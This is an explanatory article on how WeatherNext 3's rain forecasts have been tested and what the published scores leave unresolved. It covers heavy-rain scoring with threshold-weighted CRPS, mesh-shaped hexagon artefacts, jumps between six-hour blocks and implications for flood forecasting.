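Between WeatherNext 2 and WeatherNext 3, Google changed at least four things that could affect rain forecasts, and the published tests measure only their combined effect.

| Change | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherNext 3 | Test that would help isolate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain data to learn from | ECMWF | ECMWF, IMERG and PARDIG | score WeatherNext 3's analysis rain |
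| Satellite images as input | none | 12 hourly mosaics | retrain without the images |
| Rain grid | 25 km | 10 km | score averages over boxes of 25 km or more |
| Network size | 24 layers | 32 layers | train a smaller network on the new data |

Google also extended the training data back from 1979 to 1959 and replaced four separately trained networks with two that use dropout.

The first test in the table is the easiest, because WeatherNext 3 already produces analysis rain alongside its two satellite-based outputs. All three come from the same network, with the same images, grid and size. Suppose WeatherNext 2 has an error of 0.50 mm on MRMS and the PARDIG output has an error of 0.35 mm, a 30% reduction. If the analysis output had an error of 0.48 mm, nearly all of the gain would come from training on better rain data. If its error were 0.38 mm, most of the gain would come from the other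 changes. The second result would be harder to interpret, because training on satellite records may also have improved the layers that the analysis output shares.

Rasp and colleagues published this kind of comparison for temperature. At weather stations, the output trained on station readings had a substantially smaller error than the same model's analysis temperature. For rain, they scored only the two satellite-based outputs. Anyone with access to the archived forecasts and MRMS data could make the same comparison for rain, provided the model version had not been trained on the test year.

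Isolating the effect of the satellite images is harder. Google could run the trained network with average values in place of the images, as it did during training for the years before 2016. But the last training stages used only years with images, so the network may have come to rely on them unusually heavily. Retraining low-resolution versions with and without the images would be a cleaner test, and would take much less computation than repeating the full training at 10 km.

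Another experiment would be to correct ENS and WeatherNext 2 using several past years of IMERG data, then score them against MRMS alongside WeatherNext 3. The baselines would then have learned from IMERG too, but no model would have trained on MRMS. Any remaining lead for WeatherNext 3 would be much better evidence of foresight. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) makes a similar comparison for wind, using raw and corrected forecasts from ECMWF's physics-based and AI ensembles from July to November 2025.

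## Heavy rain and the realism of individual forecasts

Rasp and colleagues published threshold scores for WeatherNext 3 only up to 4 mm in six hours, which is less than 0.7 mm an hour, because they had too few cases of heavier rain. They left extreme rain to future work, so their results give almost no indication of how well the model predicts the rain that causes floods.

*Event-Aware Loss Design for Forecasting of Convective Precipitation and Lightning* (2026) classes six-hour totals of 10 mm as moderate rain, 20 mm as heavy and 40 mm as intense. Flash floods usually require tens of millimetres within a few hours, although less can cause them on paved or saturated ground. In *Evaluating extreme precipitation forecasts*, Loveday and Hertneky (2025) discarded gauge readings above 840 mm in six hours, a world-record amount, as faulty.

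A year has about 1,460 six-hour periods, so an amount that falls in one period out of a thousand occurs once or twice a year at any one place. Thousands of gauges provide many more readings, but a single large storm can soak hundreds of them at once, so the number of independent cases grows much more slowly. This makes a one-year test of heavy rain difficult but not impossible. Other researchers have used longer periods and scores designed for rare events.

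### Scoring rare downpours

CRPS covers every amount of rain, but it may not fill the gap above 4 mm. When Loveday and Hertneky split the average CRPS of two models into Brier scores at each threshold, they found that non-extreme amounts dominated the total because they occur much more often.

In an invented example, 999 six-hour periods stay dry and one brings 60 mm of rain. The old model forecasts 0.1 mm for every dry period and 40 mm for the storm, while the new model never forecasts rain.

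| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Total error in the 999 dry periods | 99.9 mm | 0 mm |
| Error in the storm | 20 mm | 60 mm |
| Total error | 119.9 mm | 60 mm |
| Total error counting only amounts above 30 mm | 20 mm | 30 mm |

The new model halves the error but misses the storm completely. The last row shows the same forecasts under a threshold-weighted CRPS, which adds up the Brier scores only for thresholds above a chosen amount t. For an ensemble with members x₁ to x_M and an observed amount y, testers first raise every value below t to t, and then calculate CRPS as usual:

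v(x) = the larger of x and t

twCRPS = (1/M) Σᵢ |v(xᵢ) − v(y)| − (1/(2M²)) Σᵢ Σⱼ |v(xᵢ) − v(xⱼ)|

With t at 30 mm, drizzle and dry weather both count as 30 mm, so removing the drizzle doesn't reduce the error. The new model's forecast for the storm also counts as 30 mm, which is 30 mm too low, while the old model's forecast is 20 mm too low. False alarms still increase the error, and a forecast of 50 mm for a dry period would add 20 mm.

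Threshold-weighted CRPS avoids rewarding exaggerated forecasts by including every period. Scoring only the periods with heavy rain would be simpler, but a model that forecast 60 mm every day would then get a perfect score in this example. Statisticians call this problem the forecaster's dilemma.

Which model performs best can depend on the score used. In April 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Science Advances* that AI models underestimate record heat, cold and wind, but they did not test rain or WeatherNext 3. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (Biegert, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) then compared three AI models with ECMWF's HRES on the same kinds of records. HRES tended to do better on scores that counted only the records that occurred, while the AI models generally did better on weighted scores that also counted false alarms. The AI models erred mainly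 by missing records, and HRES by predicting records that did not happen.

All four of those models produce single forecasts. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tested ensembles, including WeatherNext 2, on heat over land in 2022. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2's Brier score for record heat was 24% better than that of ENS. Depending on the lead time, 39–45% of the records were hotter than every ENS member predicted, while 9–17% were hotter than every WeatherNext 2 member predicted. AI ensembles can therefore forecast at least some extremes well. Rain may still be harder, since *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2025) reports much better results for extreme temperatures than for extreme rain. Hot spells cover large areas, but heavy rain depends on small-scale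 processes that ERA5 represents poorly.

### Tests of AI models on heavy rain

Loveday and Hertneky ran one of the longest tests of heavy-rain prediction, comparing 973 forecasts from January 2022 to August 2024 with rain gauges across the contiguous United States. The AI model was a version of GraphCast with a 25 km grid, started from the US weather service's analysis. The physics-based model was HRRR, a US regional model whose 3 km grid is fine enough to simulate large storms directly. Both predicted six-hour totals up to 48 hours ahead.

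To limit the double penalty for slightly misplaced storms, the researchers treated the grid values around each gauge as an ensemble. This imitates a forecaster who looks at the map around a town to judge how likely heavy rain is there. They matched the areas as closely as they could, so that one GraphCast value covered about the same ground as 63 HRRR values, and nine covered about as much as 567. For extremes, they used thresholds that the local six-hour total exceeds 1% of the time, or about 15 times a year.

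| Forecast values used | CRPS, all amounts | Threshold-weighted CRPS, wettest 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest grid value only | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| All values in areas of similar size | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better only at short lead times |

At a stricter threshold, exceeded 0.1% of the time, HRRR was significantly better in only one case: six hours ahead over the larger area.

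GraphCast's better score on extremes in the first row is misleading. HRRR's predicted amounts closely matched the range in the gauge record, whereas GraphCast was much less likely to predict heavy rain. GraphCast scored better largely because HRRR's storms were often slightly out of place, while GraphCast predicted few storms that could be misplaced. A threshold-weighted score prevents a model from gaining an advantage by removing drizzle, but it can still rate a model that rarely predicts heavy rain above one that predicts realistic storms slightly out of place.

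WeatherNext 3 should have less of this problem, because its ensemble members do not blur rain as GraphCast does and it was trained on satellite-based records. The comparison with HRRR still suggests a demanding test for it. HRRR, a regional model with a much finer grid, may provide the best available US forecasts of heavy rain later the same day, but it was not among Google's baselines.

Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, found a clearer advantage for AI. They applied the same statistical correction to GraphCast, HRES and a Chinese AI model, FuXi, and scored daily rain in 2020 with a threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast did best on rain above the monthly record, and its advantage over HRES was largest at short lead times. But the forecasts were scored against ERA5, which underestimates the highest totals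 and supplied GraphCast's training data. The grid boxes were also about 170 km wide at the equator, too large to show a local downpour. The result is better evidence that GraphCast can identify the weather patterns behind heavy rain than that it can forecast how much will fall on a town.

### What changes when a model learns from satellite rain

The most relevant evidence for WeatherNext 3 comes from Laxmi, the model described in *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model*. Its developers at X, Google's "Moonshot Factory", retrained ECMWF's AIFS ensemble model with IMERG rain data in place of ERA5's. They kept the network design and the CRPS objective, so comparing Laxmi with the original AIFS largely isolates the effect of the rain data.

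The next table shows how often the models produced very wet days, as a share of how often IMERG recorded them.

| Daily total | Laxmi | ENS |
|---|---|---|
| more than 50 mm | 68% | about 30% |
| more than 100 mm | 38% | 17% |
| more than 300 mm | none | about 10% |

The original AIFS ensemble also reached only about 30% above 50 mm. Training on satellite rain therefore roughly doubled the number of very wet days, but even Laxmi produced too few of them, and ENS still did better at the most extreme amounts. These figures measure only frequency, so a model could match IMERG perfectly on them and still forecast heavy rain in the wrong places.

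The developers checked how well the forecasts placed heavy rain in ten tropical storms that made landfall in India. At 150 mm, Laxmi had the best Brier score for seven storms, ENS for two and AIFS for one. At 250 mm, Laxmi and ENS won five each. Ten storms are too few to settle the ranking, and Laxmi had an advantage because it was scored against the record it was trained on. The developers concluded that physics-based forecasts remain essential for the highest rainfall amounts.

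For the wettest 5% of cases, Laxmi's published Brier skill score one day ahead was 54% higher than that of ENS, which makes the gain look larger than it is. A skill score measures improvement over a climate forecast, so a 54% higher score does not mean that the error fell by 54%. If the score rose from 0.20 to 0.31, for example, it would increase by 55%, but the error would fall by only 14%.

WeatherNext 3 was also trained on IMERG with CRPS, and its grid is finer than Laxmi's, so it probably produces heavy rain more often than WeatherNext 2, but it is unknown whether it puts that rain in the right place. Nath and colleagues found that ENS did better than AI models in dry, high-altitude parts of Africa, where its finer grid represents the effect of mountains on rain more closely. WeatherNext 3 matches ENS's grid spacing for rain, which might remove the AI models' disadvantage there.

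Rasp and colleagues tested one kind of extreme weather, tropical cyclones, but they scored track, wind and size rather than rain. WeatherNext 3's average errors in track and wind speed were slightly smaller than WeatherNext 2's. However, its ensemble members' forecasts of wind speed and storm size tended to be too similar, more so than WeatherNext 2's. The researchers suspect that the larger network may have fitted its cyclone training data too closely. If the same happened with extreme rain, the ensemble would underestimate the chance of the worst outcomes.

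Ensemble size sets another limit. If a flood-producing downpour has a 1% chance of occurring, there is a 53% chance that none of the 64 members will predict it, even if they are perfectly calibrated and independent. A forecast probability of zero therefore does not rule out the downpour.

### Hexagons and six-hour jumps

Each ensemble member should look like weather that could happen. WeatherNext 3's members mostly do, but some of their rain maps contain regular hexagons that follow the model's internal mesh and that no real weather system would produce.

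Alet and colleagues had already noticed the pattern in the model behind WeatherNext 2. In WeatherNext 3, it is most severe in rain and in the output trained on weather stations. It is also stronger in the PARDIG output than in the IMERG output, even though PARDIG scores better against ground radar. Rasp and colleagues attribute both the stronger pattern and the better scores to PARDIG's sharper forecasts, which make the flaws of individual ensemble members easier to see.

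The published example is a map of hourly rain forecast one day ahead. Rasp and colleagues capped its colour scale at 1 mm an hour to make the hexagons clear. All heavier rain has the same colour, so the map doesn't show how much the pattern distorts a downpour.

Averaging the 64 members does not remove the hexagons completely. They are less noticeable in the median, the middle value of the ensemble, but the median is a poor guide to heavy rain. If 20% of the members predict 40 mm and the rest predict no rain, the median is 0 mm.

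The other flaw is that a member's hourly rain jumps between six-hour blocks, when WeatherNext 3 draws new random numbers. In the station output, a member can even be too warm across the whole globe in one block and too cold in the next.

### Correct chances in each box, a wrong chance for the river

Both flaws can occur because CRPS training scores each place and hour separately, which Rasp and colleagues say allows the model to "cheat" on how places and times vary together.

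Suppose a river collects water from two neighbouring grid boxes and floods if their average rainfall exceeds 30 mm. There is a 20% chance that a broad storm drops 40 mm on both boxes. Otherwise, both stay dry. One ensemble represents this correctly. Another gives each box the same 20% chance of 40 mm but treats the boxes as independent.

| Outcome | Correct ensemble | Ensemble with independent boxes |
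|---|---|---|
| 40 mm in both boxes | 20% | 4% |
| 40 mm in one box only | 0% | 32% |
| Both boxes dry | 80% | 64% |
| Chance of 40 mm in the left box | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of 40 mm in the right box | 20% | 20% |
| Chance of a flood | 20% | 4% |

Both ensembles give each box the correct probabilities, so the training objective for single boxes gives them the same score. Both also average 8 mm of rain. But the second ensemble puts the chance of a flood at one in 25 instead of one in five. The same error can occur over time if a member fails to continue a storm from one six-hour block into the next.

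WeatherNext 3 is unlikely to be as wrong as the second ensemble, because its shared random numbers tend to make neighbouring boxes vary together. The global-average term in its training does not prevent hexagonal patterns, because a global average can be right even when the local pattern is wrong. The developers left out a similar term for the station outputs because it made the mesh patterns worse.

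### Area totals and flood forecasts

Rasp and colleagues used pooled CRPS, which scores forecasts of the average or maximum over an area, to address the concern about unrealistic combinations. They compared six-hour rain from the PARDIG output with that from ENS, using IMERG as the reference record. They found no systematic loss of skill for either averages or maximums as the areas grew.

This is useful evidence, because a model that treated neighbouring boxes as independent would do worse on areas than on single boxes. But averaging rain over a larger area partly cancels random errors, while a general tendency to forecast too much or too little rain remains. If ENS has such a bias relative to IMERG, the bias will make up a growing share of its error as the area grows. WeatherNext 3 could keep its lead even if it combined the boxes somewhat less realistically than ENS. Repeating the test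 on MRMS, or after correcting both models for bias, would help separate these effects.

The pooled scores also include all amounts of rain, so ordinary wet and dry days probably dominate them. A threshold-weighted version would show whether WeatherNext 3 gives the right chance of 40 mm across a whole river basin. Testers can easily combine the two methods by pooling the forecasts and the record first, then raising every value below the threshold to the threshold.

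Google lists flood models among the systems that can use WeatherNext forecasts. Such a model can take the rain from each ensemble member, calculate how much water reaches the river, and count the members in which the river overflows. The rain in each member must follow a realistic sequence over time, because 40 mm in one hour can cause a flood where the same amount spread over a day would not.

The pooled results are encouraging for large rivers that respond over several days, because the total rain over a wide area matters more for them than the exact hour or place. A small, steep catchment may cover only a few grid boxes and flood within hours. A jump between blocks could split a storm or shift its peak there, and no published test measures how often this happens. The 24-hour totals scored at rain gauges span several blocks, but they do not show when the rain fell within the day. In the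 paper's disclaimer, Google calls the forecasts experimental and advises people to rely on official alerts to protect life and property.

The jumps matter little to someone who reads only the chance of rain for one place and hour. That chance is the share of ensemble members that predict rain at a single point, which is close to what the model is trained to get right.

Combining the chances for several hours is harder. Suppose an app shows a 30% chance of rain in each hour of a three-hour picnic. The chance of rain at some point during the picnic is 30% if the same members are wet in all three hours, 66% if the hours are independent, and 90% if different members are wet each hour. The app could calculate this chance by counting the members with rain in at least one of the hours, but the result would depend on how realistically each member links one hour to the next. If the picnic crossed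 the boundary between two six-hour blocks and the model linked the blocks too weakly, the app would probably overstate the risk of rain.
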